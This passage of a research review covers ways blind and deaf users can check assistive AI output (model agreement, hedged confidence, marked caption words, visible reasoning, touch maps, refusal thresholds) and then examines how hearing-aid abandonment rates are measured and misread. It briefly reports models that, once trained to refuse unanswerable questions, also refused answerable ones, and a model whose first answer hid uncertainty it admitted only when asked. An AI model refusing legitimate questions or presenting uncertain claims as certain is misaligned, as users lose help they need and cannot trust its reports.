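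Real models probably fall somewhere between. Suppose glare makes all three fail on 5% of labels, and their remaining errors are independent, with each model still wrong 10% of the time overall. About 6% of unanimous answers are then wrong, which is better than 10% but about 40 times the rate of 1 in 730 expected if all errors were independent. A user who hears "all three models agree" may well assume a rate closer to 1 in 730.

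Repeating a question to the same model is an even weaker check. It exposes answers that vary by chance, but a model that consistently misreads a font will misread it every time. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel's prototype, "9 of 9" therefore means that three models agreed on all three tries, and it should not be counted as nine independent answers.

In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) watched 12 blind screen reader users do spreadsheet tasks with AI tools of their choice. Nine used a second model to check the first one's output. Agreement between models or between separate chats sometimes gave them false confidence, because the models' errors were correlated. Every participant did some checking, but they missed about half of the visual errors, such as missing charts and wrong colours. There were only 15 visual errors, too few for a reliable rate.

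Agreement between models on a medication dose justifies somewhat more confidence, but it does not replace a pharmacist or an electronic tag.

### Stating doubt in words and numbers

A tool can also attach an estimate of its own accuracy to each answer. The early evidence with blind users comes from MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. The researchers first sat with six blind Twitter users who went through 14 posts whose pictures had automatic descriptions, four of them completely wrong. They had warned participants about errors and explained that phrases like "I'm not really sure but I think" reflected the software's confidence.

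The warnings did little to make errors noticeable. In one post, Hillary Clinton wrote about proving wrong the people who say our best days are behind us. The picture showed her walking on to a stage, but the software described it, with low confidence, as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman reconciled the description with the text by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said she trusted the descriptions only 50% and normally asked her daughter before reposting a picture, but she thought she would probably have reposted this one.

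MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Everyone heard ten posts, with the confidence estimate worded in one of four ways. Some heard "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". The other two versions used words instead of percentages. Mentioning the chance of error lowered trust in descriptions that did not fit the post, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and did not change trust in descriptions that fitted. Percentages and words worked about equally well.

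The researchers sorted the descriptions by how well they fitted the post, not by whether they were correct, so this result doesn't establish better resolution. Of the four descriptions that fitted best, one described two otters as a bear and another mistakenly mentioned broccoli in a dish of pasta with pesto. The wording made people more likely to doubt descriptions that already sounded odd, but it had no measurable effect on trust in a group that included plausible mistakes, the kind users most need help with.

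The software's estimates were sometimes badly wrong. It gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse on a green field. Some participants heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before that description, and they would have been better off with no estimate.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reported a larger effect in a puzzle task, though it was not about disabled users. The 210 participants read exchanges in which one partner gave instructions for placing a piece and the other reported back. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the piece was to be in the right place.

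| Type of message | How confident it sounded | Rated correctness | Right moves rated higher than wrong ones by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Detailed description | 85.7 | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| "Self-hedged" (exploratory) | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |
| Participant could see the board | 83.3 | 53.7 | 26.6 |

When messages were generic, people rated wrong moves as highly as right ones. Hedged messages helped them tell the two apart about as much as seeing the board did. The self-hedged messages sounded just as unsure but helped much less, probably because hedges help only when they fall mainly on wrong answers. Detail helped even without hedges, perhaps because it gave people something specific to compare with the instructions.

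Language models have trouble hedging in the right places. Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for these models than for older predictive systems. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), a study of AI descriptions of charts, neither of two models indicated any uncertainty by default. When asked later, Claude listed items as uncertain that it had earlier presented as highly certain. Asking can therefore reveal uncertainty that the first answer omitted, but users have to think to ask, and the listed items are not necessarily the wrong ones. An interviewee in *More Than Just Access* caught an error in a measurement only because they knew the subject, since the tool had given no sign of uncertainty.

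Occasional hedging also leads people to treat its absence as a guarantee of accuracy. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel's trial, one woman found the description of a bar chart very reliable because it never said "perhaps", but that chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

An assessor can test whether a tool's hedges are informative by taking 20 saved answers with a hedge and 20 without, having a sighted helper mark each as right or wrong, and comparing the two error rates. If the rates are about the same, the user should ignore the hedges.

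### Marking doubtful words in captions

Speech recognition software usually gives each word a confidence score, and captions can mark the words that score below a threshold. These marks could be very useful to a deaf reader, who often has another source to turn to. "If I know the words with errors, I can focus on lip-reading," said a student interviewed for *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025).

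In that project, 24 Sinhala-speaking students aged 13 to 19 at a school for the deaf read captions through augmented-reality glasses. The researchers used a confidence threshold of 99.5% and compared unmarked captions with four ways of marking uncertain words. Students ranked a red squiggly underline first, followed by an emoticon beside the word, italics, no marking and bold. The underline scored 4.2 out of 5 for clarity, against 2.6 for italics. Students already knew it from word processors, which may partly explain its success. All four kinds of marking distracted readers more than unmarked captions did, and bold and emoticons were the most distracting.

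These ratings do not show whether the marks were on the right words, and the study did not count how many errors students noticed. In the earlier example, captions had 7 or 8 wrong words a minute. If the software marks 15 words a minute, including half of the errors, a reader sees a mark every four seconds, about three in four marks are false alarms, and half of the errors still look normal. She may reasonably decide to ignore the marks. Raising the certainty threshold would catch more errors but produce more false alarms, and lowering it would do the reverse.

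Pucci's doctoral thesis, *Multi-modality For All*, found a medium correlation between a word's confidence score and whether the word was right. She then tested colour-coded captions on a lecture in English with 16 university students who spoke English as a second language. One colour scheme showed a trend towards better comprehension, but the study compared four display formats with so few students that the trend needs testing in a larger trial. The students were also not recruited as deaf people, who can't compare the captions with the sound in the same way.

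### Explanations and visible reasoning

Explanations are meant to let people judge an answer by seeing how the model reached it. For image models, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, so a blind person cannot use it. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies of explanation methods and found that evaluations rarely included disabled people and that most explanations were visual. In their own preliminary test, non-visual users understood simplified explanations more easily than detailed ones.

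Turning the heatmap into speech solves only part of the problem. A blind woman could hear that the model based its answer on the upper left of the label but still not know whether the dose is printed there. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026), a review and position paper, raises this problem for the whole field by asking how people can contest an error when they cannot perceive the ground truth.

Language models can also show written reasoning, which a screen reader can in principle read. Ten of Perera and colleagues' 12 participants found that it helped them build confidence, but the controls for opening it were often hard to find, and screen readers skipped past them to the answer. Participants also tended to trust interfaces more when they worked well with a screen reader, and one accepted such a tool's output even when the data was wrong. Confidence is the wrong measure of success, because reasoning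 that reads well may reassure a user about a wrong answer. The study did not compare how many errors people caught with and without the reasoning.

Such access problems are common. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, cites earlier findings that ChatGPT had unlabelled buttons and lacked the headings that screen reader users navigate by. Before counting visible reasoning as a safeguard, an assessor should watch the user try to open it with her own screen reader.

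Many people would rather question the tool than read an explanation, and Sakib and colleagues found a strong preference for back-and-forth conversation. One participant liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. As with the price of the dog bed, the model may have changed its answer only because of the hint in the question. Some of Perera and colleagues' participants started a new chat so that the first answer could not influence the second, though the same model may still make the same mistake.

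References to the source are another option, especially for documents. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific and technical documents and links its answers to the records behind them. The paper cautions that a reference doesn't establish that an answer is correct, and that nobody has yet tested whether opening a data record or going back to the original PDF is a practical check for a blind reader.

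A design that looks easy to check to a sighted developer can take much more effort for the person who needs it, which means a much larger c in the formula for when checking is worthwhile. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of technical support for blind computer users, described carrying out each AI instruction, listening to the screen reader's response and retracing their steps to make sure nothing had broken. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes or longer. One participant repeated wrong instructions for a screen reader setting two or three times, thinking the fault might be their own.

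### Checking by touch on the same surface

Some designs let users check a spoken answer with their hands, without leaving the tool. Eight people did this with a trackpad map that Liu and colleagues built. The map shows the area within 400 metres of a chosen place, and each point on the trackpad always corresponds to the same point on the map. A hum grows louder as the finger approaches a building, and when the finger crosses the building's edge, the trackpad vibrates and the computer speaks the building's name.

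Checking by touch is easier than finding a second device or a sighted person, but it works for only some kinds of error. Before the study, the researchers tested the AI on 393 questions, and its answers matched the map on 83% of them. It did best on whether a place was on the map (98%) and on direction and distance from the finger (95% or more), which are the claims users can check by touch. Errors were more common on other kinds of question, where touch may help less.

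The map and the AI's answers also rely on the same public map data. If that data puts a café on the wrong side of the street, the trackpad and the AI will give the same wrong location, and the traveller won't discover the mistake until they get there.

Touch may make people more sceptical of AI descriptions in general. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites ImageExplorer, a system that lets users explore the layers of a picture by touch and that made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. An AI model usually has to locate and label the objects in such a picture, so users can notice when two labels make no sense together but cannot feel the objects themselves.

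### Refusing, guiding the camera and handing over

When a tool cannot give a reliable answer, it may be safest to give none. The value of refusing depends on the stakes. Ignoring the time already spent, an unchecked answer is worth having when pb > (1 − p)L, which means that the chance of its being right must satisfy

p > L / (b + L)

With the soup can from the earlier example (b = 10, L = 5), an answer is worth hearing if it has more than a 33% chance of being right. For the medicine label (b = 10, L = 10,000), the chance has to exceed 99.9%. If the user badly needs to know the dose tonight, and knowing it is worth 600 minutes to her (b = 600), the threshold falls to about 94%. No single refusal threshold suits all three cases, because one strict enough for medicine would make the app almost useless in the kitchen. A designer therefore needs either to let users set the threshold or to treat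 medicine labels differently.

Refusal also requires good confidence estimates. When Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to make models refuse unanswerable questions, two of the models began refusing answerable ones as well.

Captioning software can withhold labels when its confidence is low. *Speaker-Aware Affective Captioning for Multi-Speaker STEM Talk in Inclusive Classrooms* describes captions that label a speaker's emotion, for example as calm, and show how confident the software is. When confidence falls below 0.4, "Listening..." replaces the label. This prevents some wrong labels, but a student could easily take "Listening..." to mean that the software is still processing. "Emotion unclear" would be more informative.

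When an app can't answer, it is most useful if it tells the user what to do next. If a label is cut off, for example, the app can tell her to move the phone to the left, then answer from a second photograph. The version of Be My AI in *Say It My Way* gave little or no such guidance, and participants asked for it. Retaking pictures had often solved the problem for them, so better guidance would probably help, though the study didn't test it. Guidance could also correct users' habit of blaming themselves for errors. Sakib and colleagues recommend that tools explicitly report problems with the photograph, so that a user who hears no such report has some reason to suspect the model.

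As a last resort, users can ask a person for help. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study already does this with money and documents, hanging up and calling a human volunteer when the AI is "acting weird". An app could offer to make that call whenever its models disagree about a number. But if the models all made the same error, the user would not get the offer, so for medicine labels it would be safer to offer a person every time. Sakib and colleagues also want AI agents to ask for explicit confirmation before any step that the user cannot undo.

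### Protection that people may not want

Features that reduce overreliance tend to slow people down. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with crowd workers on a visual task, in which the designs that most reduced overreliance received the least favourable ratings. If that holds for assistive AI, people could stop using the safest tools.

Evidence from disabled users is more encouraging. Fourteen of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's 15 participants preferred some form of variation to a single description, and the format they liked best was part of the design that exposed the most errors. The deaf students ranked the red underline above unmarked captions even though it distracted them. People who cannot see or hear the original have more to lose from a missed error than crowd workers do, so they may value warnings more. One of MacLeod and colleagues' participants was shaken to learn how wrong some descriptions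 were, but still preferred more information that might be wrong to less that was reliable.

These preferences come from short studies, however, in which people were often looking for errors and weren't trying to get an everyday task done, such as cooking dinner. In daily use, the extra time adds up. Suppose a summary of disagreements adds 30 seconds to each answer, and a blind woman reads 20 food labels and one medicine label a day. Using the summary for every label would take her more than ten minutes a day. In the earlier soup example, a check was worth less than 15 seconds, so she would be right to turn the feature off for food. But if she can only turn it off everywhere, she also loses it for medicine. Showing the summary only for medicine would add 30 seconds to her day.

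When participants could try Chen, Iyer and Pavel's prototype on their own pictures, 14 of the 18 they chose involved high stakes, such as health, appliances or the path of a tornado. This suggests they wanted checks when the stakes were high. A sensible default is a short answer for everyday objects and a compulsory check for medicine. Users also need a quick way to request the check for anything else, because the stakes can depend on information the tool doesn't have, such as a dinner guest's nut allergy.

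Nobody in these studies used a protective feature long enough to show whether it made them more or less likely to keep the tool. An assessor who sets one up should return after a few weeks to check whether the user still has it switched on. If the user has turned it off, a less demanding version would be more useful, even if it is less thorough, as long as she will use it on her medicine.

| Feature | Errors it can expose | Burden on the user | Strength of evidence |
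|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of disagreements between models | Claims on which models differ, but not errors they share | More to listen to, and doubts about some correct claims | Moderate: one controlled trial with 15 blind and low-vision people, on difficult pictures only |
| Doubt stated in words or numbers | Answers with low confidence estimates | A few extra words, and false reassurance when there is no hedge | Weak to moderate: a small effect among 100 blind and visually impaired people, and a larger one in a puzzle task |
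| Marked words in captions | Words the software scored as uncertain | Distraction while reading | Weak: ratings by 24 deaf students, with no count of errors found |
| Visible reasoning | Faulty steps that the user can recognise | Reading time, and controls that screen readers may skip | Weak: 12 blind users reported more confidence, which may be misplaced |
| References to sources | Claims that the source contradicts | Slow to follow with a screen reader | Untested as a check for blind readers |
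| Touch check on a map | Wrong positions, directions and distances, but not errors in the map | Time to explore by hand | Weak to moderate: eight of 14 users made such checks, but nobody counted missed errors |
| Refusal to answer | Questions that the picture cannot settle | Loss of some correct answers | Tests of models only |
| Camera guidance | Errors caused by framing, blur or glare | Another photograph | Indirect: retaking pictures often helped |
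| Handing over to a person | Most visual errors, including those that models share | Waiting and loss of privacy | Interviews only |

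## Measuring who stops using a device and predicting it, with hearing aids as the main case

People may give up an AI tool because its warnings slow them down, or keep it because they never notice its errors. Finding out which happens requires following users for months, and hardly any studies of AI tools have done this. Researchers have been counting abandoned devices of other kinds since the 1980s, and the hearing aid studies show what researchers can learn from such counts and how easily the counts can mislead.

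### The survey behind the 29% figure

The often quoted abandonment rate of about 29% comes from a survey in *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993). They asked 227 adults with various disabilities how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked and whether they still used them. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. The rate was higher for mobility aids than for other categories, and it peaked in the first year and again after five years.

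*Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports four factors significantly related to abandonment: failure to consider the user's opinion when choosing the device, ease of obtaining it, poor performance, and a change in the user's needs or priorities. The change in needs or priorities had the strongest association.

One likely reason people give up devices that were easy to obtain is that they accept things they didn't have to pay or wait for, even if they don't much want them. Free AI apps are even easier to obtain, so many people probably install one, try it twice and forget about it. An abandonment rate for everyone who installed an app would therefore be a poor measure of how well it serves the people who need it.

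A retrospective survey like this can show roughly how much equipment goes unused and what reasons people remember, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. A device's failure may shape how its user remembers the appointment where she got it, for example as one where nobody listened. The survey also counted devices, not people, so one person with many devices could outweigh several people with one each. The overall rate of disuse also depends partly on how old the respondents' devices were, because a device obtained last month has had little time to fall out of use.

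### How the definition makes the rate

Naylor, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Pre-Fitting Factors and 2-Year Hearing Aid Use Persistence*, used medical records instead of relying on people's memory. They studied 284,175 US veterans aged 50 or over who obtained hearing aids through the Department of Veterans Affairs, mostly between 2012 and 2014. Two years after the fitting, 65.3% still counted as users, meaning they had ordered batteries at least once in the previous 18 months.

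This definition can count people as users long after they have stopped. A man who ordered batteries seven months after his fitting and then put the aids in a drawer would still count as a user at two years. Earlier work on the same measure found that moderate changes to the 18-month window or the two-year date made little difference, but any measure based on battery orders detects stopping late and cannot work for rechargeable aids.

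Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, pooled 21 studies with 12,696 people in total and got a similar figure, with 62.3% using their aids. The similarity means little because the studies' results varied so widely that chance explains less than 1% of the differences between them (I² = 99.31%). Given the reported spread, the true rate in another study of this kind could be anywhere from about 21% to 100%. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so some results were probably more likely than others to be published.

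Belz, Gmeinwieser and colleagues (2025) used a strict definition of use in *Results from AD-HEARING*. They asked 28 new hearing aid owners in Germany about their daily use after six months, and classed the 17 who wore their aids for eight hours a day or less as non-users. Comparing heavy users with everyone else makes sense in a study of how hearing aids affect thinking and well-being. But this definition of non-users includes people who wear their aids for several hours every day, so the result could easily be misread as 61% having given up.

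National surveys in Wales asked a simpler question: "Do you usually wear a hearing aid?" *Adoption, use and non-use of hearing aids* (2020) analysed the answers from 2004 to 2018 and found that about 50% of people who had ever tried an aid wore it most of the time, 30% some of the time and 20% never.

| Source | People counted | What counted as use | Share using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naylor and colleagues | US veterans two years after fitting | One battery order in 18 months | 65% |
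| Marcos-Alonso and colleagues | People in 21 studies | Any use, as each study recorded it | 62% |
| Welsh surveys | Adults who had ever tried an aid | Wearing it at least some of the time | About 80% |
| Belz and colleagues | New owners after six months | More than eight hours a day | 39% |

A woman who wears her hearing aids for three hours every evening to talk to her family would count as a persistent user by her battery orders, a "some of the time" user in the Welsh surveys, and a non-user by Belz and colleagues' definition. Whether three hours is enough depends on how much of the day she needs to hear other people, which none of these definitions includes.

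The Welsh analysis also compares 26 earlier surveys, whose non-use rates ran from about zero to 57%. Part of the range comes from who ran the survey and who responded. The median rate was 5% when the clinic that had supplied the aids ran the survey and 7% when independent researchers did, perhaps because patients wanted to please the clinic. People who don't wear their aids are also less likely to return a questionnaire about them, and every survey that found more than 20% non-use had a response rate above 76%. The 57% came from a screening programme that encouraged people who had not sought help to try hearing aids. These surveys differed in several ways at once, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

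### Tracing the figure of 78%

Barak Ventura and colleagues give a much higher figure for hearing aids, writing that "contemporary abandonment reaches alarming rates of up to 78%". They cite the 2005 edition of *Living in the State of Stuck*, a book by the psychologist Marcia Scherer. Petrie and colleagues give the same figure, citing the book's 1996 edition and a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack. The figure is therefore at least 25 years old and predates most of today's hearing aid technology.

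Neither article says how many people the figure covers, how long they had owned their aids or what counted as abandonment. "Up to" means 78% was the highest rate found, not a typical one. It is well above the highest rate in the 26 surveys compared in the Welsh analysis.

Jiménez-Arberas and Díez (2021), in *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies*, repeat the 78% in their introduction, but they found a much lower rate themselves. When they contacted hearing aid users in Spain again after 12 months, 25 of 127 (20%) had stopped using their aids. Their article also quotes a World Health Organization estimate that 77% of Europeans who would benefit from a hearing aid do not use one. That figure includes people who never obtained an aid, so it mostly measures uptake. There is no evidence that the 78% came from confusing people who never had an aid with people who stopped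 using one, but readers should check whether any very high non-use rate includes people who never had the device.

The 78% figure should not guide decisions about supplying or funding hearing aids until it is clear whom it describes. The Welsh figure of about 20% is a better estimate of complete non-use, at least where aids are free. That is lower than the share of patients who do not keep to long-term medical treatment, which is around half according to the Welsh analysis.

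### Asking wearers and reading logs

Many hearing aids record how long they have been switched on. This record doesn't depend on the wearer's memory or wish to please the audiologist. But it includes time when an aid is running on the bedside table, and it doesn't show whether the wearer spent the hours without her aids quietly alone or at a family party.

People's answers can also contradict each other. *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment* reports on 455 older adults, 454 of whom answered a question about whether they used their hearing aids. Of these, 81 said they never did, which leaves 373 users. Yet 419 people answered a second question about how much of the day they wore their aids, so at least 46 of the people who said they "never" used them also answered the second question. Some may have been remembering an earlier period.

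The label "non-user" is also unclear when people apply it to themselves. Ritter, Barker and Scharp (2020), in *Using attribution theory to explore the reasons adults with hearing loss*, interviewed 20 Americans who considered themselves non-users. On a questionnaire, three reported wearing their aids for most or all of their waking hours. The question covered both past and present use, which may explain some of these answers. Others may have felt like non-users because they took their aids out in important situations.

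Belz and colleagues and the Welsh surveys relied on self-report alone. An audiologist who has both a patient's report and the device's usage log can learn more from how they differ than from either one. If a man says he wears his aids all day and the log shows an average of four hours a day, he may be exaggerating, or he may mean all day on the two days a week when he goes out. Going through the last week with him, day by day, can help the audiologist find out which.

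### Who keeps wearing hearing aids

Naylor and colleagues considered only factors recorded before the fitting, such as hearing tests, diagnoses and marital status. Their statistical model estimates the effect of each factor as an odds ratio, holding the others constant. The odds of persisting are the number of people who persisted divided by the number who stopped, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio below 1 means the first group was less likely to persist.

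| Group | Still using aids at two years | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mild hearing loss | 51.0% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Moderate hearing loss | 66.3% | 1.51 |
| Severe hearing loss | 78.2% | 2.45 |
| Profound hearing loss | 79.7% | 2.73 |
| Experienced users | 72.6% | 1 (comparison group) |
| New users | 53.8% | 0.56 |
| Married | 68.3% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Never married | 51.7% | 0.62 |
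| White | 66.6% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Black | 47.0% | 0.56 |

People with mild hearing loss can often manage without hearing aids, so they benefit less from wearing them than people with profound loss, who miss most conversation without them. The same discomfort is therefore more likely to outweigh the benefit for people with mild loss.

Experience is harder to interpret. In this study, experienced users are those who had already obtained an aid from the veterans' health system. People who disliked their first aid are less likely to come back for another, so the experienced group excludes many of those who would have stopped. The gap between 53.8% for new users and 72.6% for experienced users therefore doesn't show that a new user's chances of continuing will rise to 72.6% with experience.

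The adjustment changes how persistence varies with age. Before it, persistence rose steadily from 50.8% of veterans in their fifties to 73.1% of those aged 90 or over, but older people also tend to have worse hearing. After adjustment, persistence peaked among people in their seventies, and those aged 90 or over were about as likely to persist as those in their fifties.

Persistence was lower among patients with dementia, other mental health conditions, several chronic illnesses or a recent hospital stay. It was also lower among those living in poorer areas, even though the aids, repairs and batteries were free. Naylor and colleagues suggest that illness and treatment already take up much of a person's capacity, so a hearing aid has to bring an exceptional benefit to be worth the extra work. This explanation fits the pattern, but the records don't include patients' reasons for stopping, and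 98.4% of the patients were men.

### Why the model cannot predict for one person

With so many patients, even small differences between groups are statistically clear, but predicting what one patient will do is much harder. The usual measure of how well a model does this is the area under the curve, or AUC. If one veteran who kept using his hearing aids and one who stopped are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher probability of persisting to the one who persisted. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model scored 0.69.

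With such overlap, a clinic that marked every new user as likely to stop would have been wrong about roughly 54% of them. It would also have missed nearly half of those who stopped, because experienced users were the larger group and more than a quarter of them stopped too.

The model's predictions match the observed rates for groups quite well, but Naylor and colleagues did not intend it to predict individual outcomes. They propose using the risk factors as signs that someone may need more help. An extra follow-up call to every new user wastes little if half of them don't need it. Refusing a hearing aid to a man with mild hearing loss because people like him often stop would be a much worse use of the data, since 51% of them persisted.

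Whether people keep using a hearing aid depends in large part on what happens after the fitting, when they find out whether it helps and whether it hurts. The model used no data on either.

### Benefit, comfort, stigma and expectations

Discomfort and lack of perceived benefit were the most common reasons for rejecting hearing aids in the studies that Marcos-Alonso and colleagues reviewed. In the study of distance from the clinic, 81 older adults had stopped using their aids and could choose more than one reason. Of these, 34 said that noisy situations were disturbing, 21 got little or no benefit, 20 mentioned poor fit or comfort, and 19 had trouble with tasks such as adjusting the volume. AI noise reduction should ease the problem with noise, but a better score in a soundproof booth doesn't establish that people will wear the aids for longer.

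The Spanish follow-up is the best evidence that low perceived benefit comes before stopping. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez asked participants to rate how their device affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, from −3 (much reduced) to +3 (much increased), then checked a year later who had stopped using it. People who kept their hearing aids had rated the effect on self-esteem at 1.75 on average, compared with −0.40 for those who later gave them up. Because participants gave their ratings before stopping, they could not have adjusted them to justify having stopped.

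The difference is large, but only 25 people stopped using their aids, and the researchers had no hearing tests and recruited a convenience sample through associations and residential centres. Some of the low scorers may already have been wearing their aids very little, in which case their ratings were a sign that they were already giving them up. Even then, the ratings would be useful to an audiologist, who could ask the same questions at a routine visit while there is time to change something.

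Stigma is harder to measure. Ritter and colleagues interviewed 20 people and found it among nine reasons for not wearing hearing aids, along with discomfort, cost, distrust of professionals and feeling that the aids were unnecessary. Interviews with so few people can show that stigma matters to some, but not how many would wear their aids without it. Naylor and colleagues had no data on stigma, though they suggest it might explain why veterans in their fifties were less likely to keep using their aids than those in their seventies.

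Reviews disagree about whether expectations affect hearing aid use. Naylor and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Knudsen and colleagues that lists expectations among the factors unlikely to influence use. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues cite a review by Ng and colleagues that includes expectation among the factors affecting adoption and use. The 2010 review's conclusion about expectations is not very secure, because the review also classed measured hearing loss as unlikely to matter, and hearing loss was one of the strongest predictors among the veterans.

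Some of the confusion may arise because most of the studies in these reviews did not separate obtaining an aid from continuing to wear it. High hopes could easily make a person more likely to buy an aid and then more likely to be disappointed by it, and a study that combined the two stages might find no effect. High hopes could also help someone keep wearing an aid through a difficult first month. The hearing aid evidence therefore doesn't settle whether exaggerated advertising makes people give up AI tools.

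### When people stop because they have recovered

Age-related hearing loss rarely improves, so a person who says she no longer needs her hearing aid usually means she can manage without it. But after a stroke, many people regain the ability that an assistive device was replacing. In *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, Ro, An and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people in South Korea who had had a stroke about 14 years earlier on average, and asked about every device they had used since.

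All five people who had used a walker had stopped using it, and the only reason recorded was functional improvement, so the 100% abandonment rate reflected better walking. Four of six people with ankle-foot orthoses, braces that support the ankle, had also stopped wearing them, but mainly because the brace no longer fitted a limb that kept changing.

Ro and colleagues use "discontinuation" for when people stop using a device because they no longer need it, and "abandonment", more narrowly than usual, for when they stop because it does not suit them or their surroundings. The distinction is sound, but the researchers could not always apply it. All nine people who had used a standing frame had stopped, often for a combination of reasons that included recovery, cost, bulk and replacement by another device. For example, someone might have recovered enough to do without a frame that also took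 up too much space at home. Participants were also recalling decisions from many years earlier, sometimes with help from caregivers.

A service can still get a more useful figure by asking people who stopped using a device whether they still need it. Suppose it supplies 100 devices and 40 are out of use a year later. Twenty-five of their owners have recovered, five have found something better, and ten still need the device but found that it didn't suit them. The abandonment rate is 40%. But only 70 people still needed the device they had received, the 60 who were using it and the ten it didn't suit. The service should try to reduce the abandonment rate among those 70, which is 14%.

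The usual abandonment rate is also inflated because it counts people who switched to something better. Petrie and colleagues call such switching a "good" type of abandonment and give the example of blind people who stopped using special colour detectors once a phone app could do the same job.

Some people who abandon a device have never used it. Ro and colleagues cite a survey of 749 users of the Italian health service, 17.9% of whom had abandoned their device within seven months. Of those, 40%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, said they had never used it. Something probably went wrong when their device was chosen, delivered or explained, since they had neither recovered nor grown tired of it through use.

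### Refusing a device for good reasons

Sorting people who stop using a device into those who recovered and those whom the device failed still assumes that anyone who needs help should use the device. Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Minor Resistance*. They object to treating adoption as proof that a device fits and abandonment as proof that it doesn't, because this assumes that use is always desirable and that people choose freely.

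Their argument comes from eight months of fieldwork at a Seattle non-profit that lends devices to disabled people and their families. Most of the families have low incomes, and many are immigrants or refugees. Getting a device can mean assessments, paperwork and dealings with insurers or schools that have treated the family badly before. The device may also not suit the family's life. Most communication devices are designed with English as the main language, so a family that speaks little English may reasonably leave one out of its daily routine. Hsueh and colleagues use the term "minor resistance" for the small, often improvised ways in which people keep control in such situations. They want designers to make choosing easier, whatever the person chooses, instead of maximising use.

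In the veterans' records, 47.0% of Black veterans persisted with their hearing aids, compared with 66.6% of white veterans, and the gap remained after adjustment for health, hearing and income. Naylor and colleagues recommend community engagement, diversity training and work to increase trust. By Hsueh and colleagues' argument, an assessor should also ask what the service demanded of these patients and whether some of them had good reason to decline, though the records don't contain the information needed to answer either question.

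A service can also go wrong by describing all non-use as a choice, because this gives it an excuse not to repair an earmould that hurts. Fieldwork with one organisation can't show what share of unused devices people have deliberately refused. An assessor can often find out whether a particular person has refused a device by asking, "If we fixed that, would you want it back?" Someone who says yes has a problem with the device or the service. If they say no and are satisfied with another way of doing the task, the assessor should record their decision and stop trying to change it.

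The same argument applies to people who keep using a device. Hsueh and colleagues cite research in which people kept using unusable technology because an institution gave them no alternative. A high persistence rate may therefore be partly due to people who would stop if they could.

### What is known about AI tools

Barak Ventura and colleagues say that blind people may abandon apps at least as often as people abandon hearing aids, but they call the evidence for this anecdotal. The two studies they cite concern the popularity of phone apps in general and apps for mental health and healthy living. They also report that 87% of people with visual impairments are interested in AI assistants, but this figure doesn't measure how many keep using one. The possible causes of abandonment they want tested include poor experiences, rapid changes in features and competition from other apps.

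The nearest comparison here for blindness and low vision comes from a clinic that supplied devices such as magnifiers and filters. After three months, people had abandoned 17% of them. A magnifier works the same way every day and an AI app may not, so the figure is only a rough reference point for how many people would give up an app.

Some of the hearing aid findings may also apply to assistive AI. People with more severe hearing loss are more likely to keep using their hearing aids, so totally blind people may keep using a description app for longer than people with some useful sight. New users may need the most support. Nobody has tested either prediction.

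Hours of use is a worse measure for image description apps than for hearing aids. A hearing aid should help whenever other people are talking, but an image description app used for five minutes a month can be valuable if it reads someone a letter from the hospital. Total use can also rise because poor answers force someone to take four photographs instead of one, and fall because she has learned the layout of her new microwave and needs less help.

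Counting each app's users separately would also make some people seem to have given up on AI when they haven't. If a man switches from one description app to another, the first maker loses a customer, but he still relies on AI to read his mail.

### A plan for 30, 90 and 365 days

Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest measuring continued use after 30, 90 and 365 days, together with task completion, errors, training time, satisfaction and quality of life. The older studies support several early checks. Many of the Italian devices were never used, which a check at 30 days would reveal. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues cite a study in which 21.7% of hearing aid owners stopped using them, mostly within six months, so a first check at one year would come too late to help most of those who stopped. Phillips and Zhao found a second peak in abandonment after five years, which is a reason to keep checking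 yearly.

Before supplying the tool, the assessor and the user should write down the three to five tasks she wants it for and how she does them now. At each date, the assessor asks about every task:

- Did the task come up in the past week?
- How did you do it?
- If you didn't use the tool, why not?
- If we fixed that problem, would you use it again?

The first question prevents the common mistake of counting people as having stopped using a device when they had no occasion to use it, such as an app for reading post in a week when none arrived. For the third question, the assessor should offer a list of reasons that includes recovery, a better alternative, wrong answers, slowness, discomfort, embarrassment, privacy, cost, breakdown and never having learned to use the tool. People often have several reasons, so they should be able to pick more than one and then say which mattered most.

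The results for a blind woman with a description app might look like this (the example is invented):

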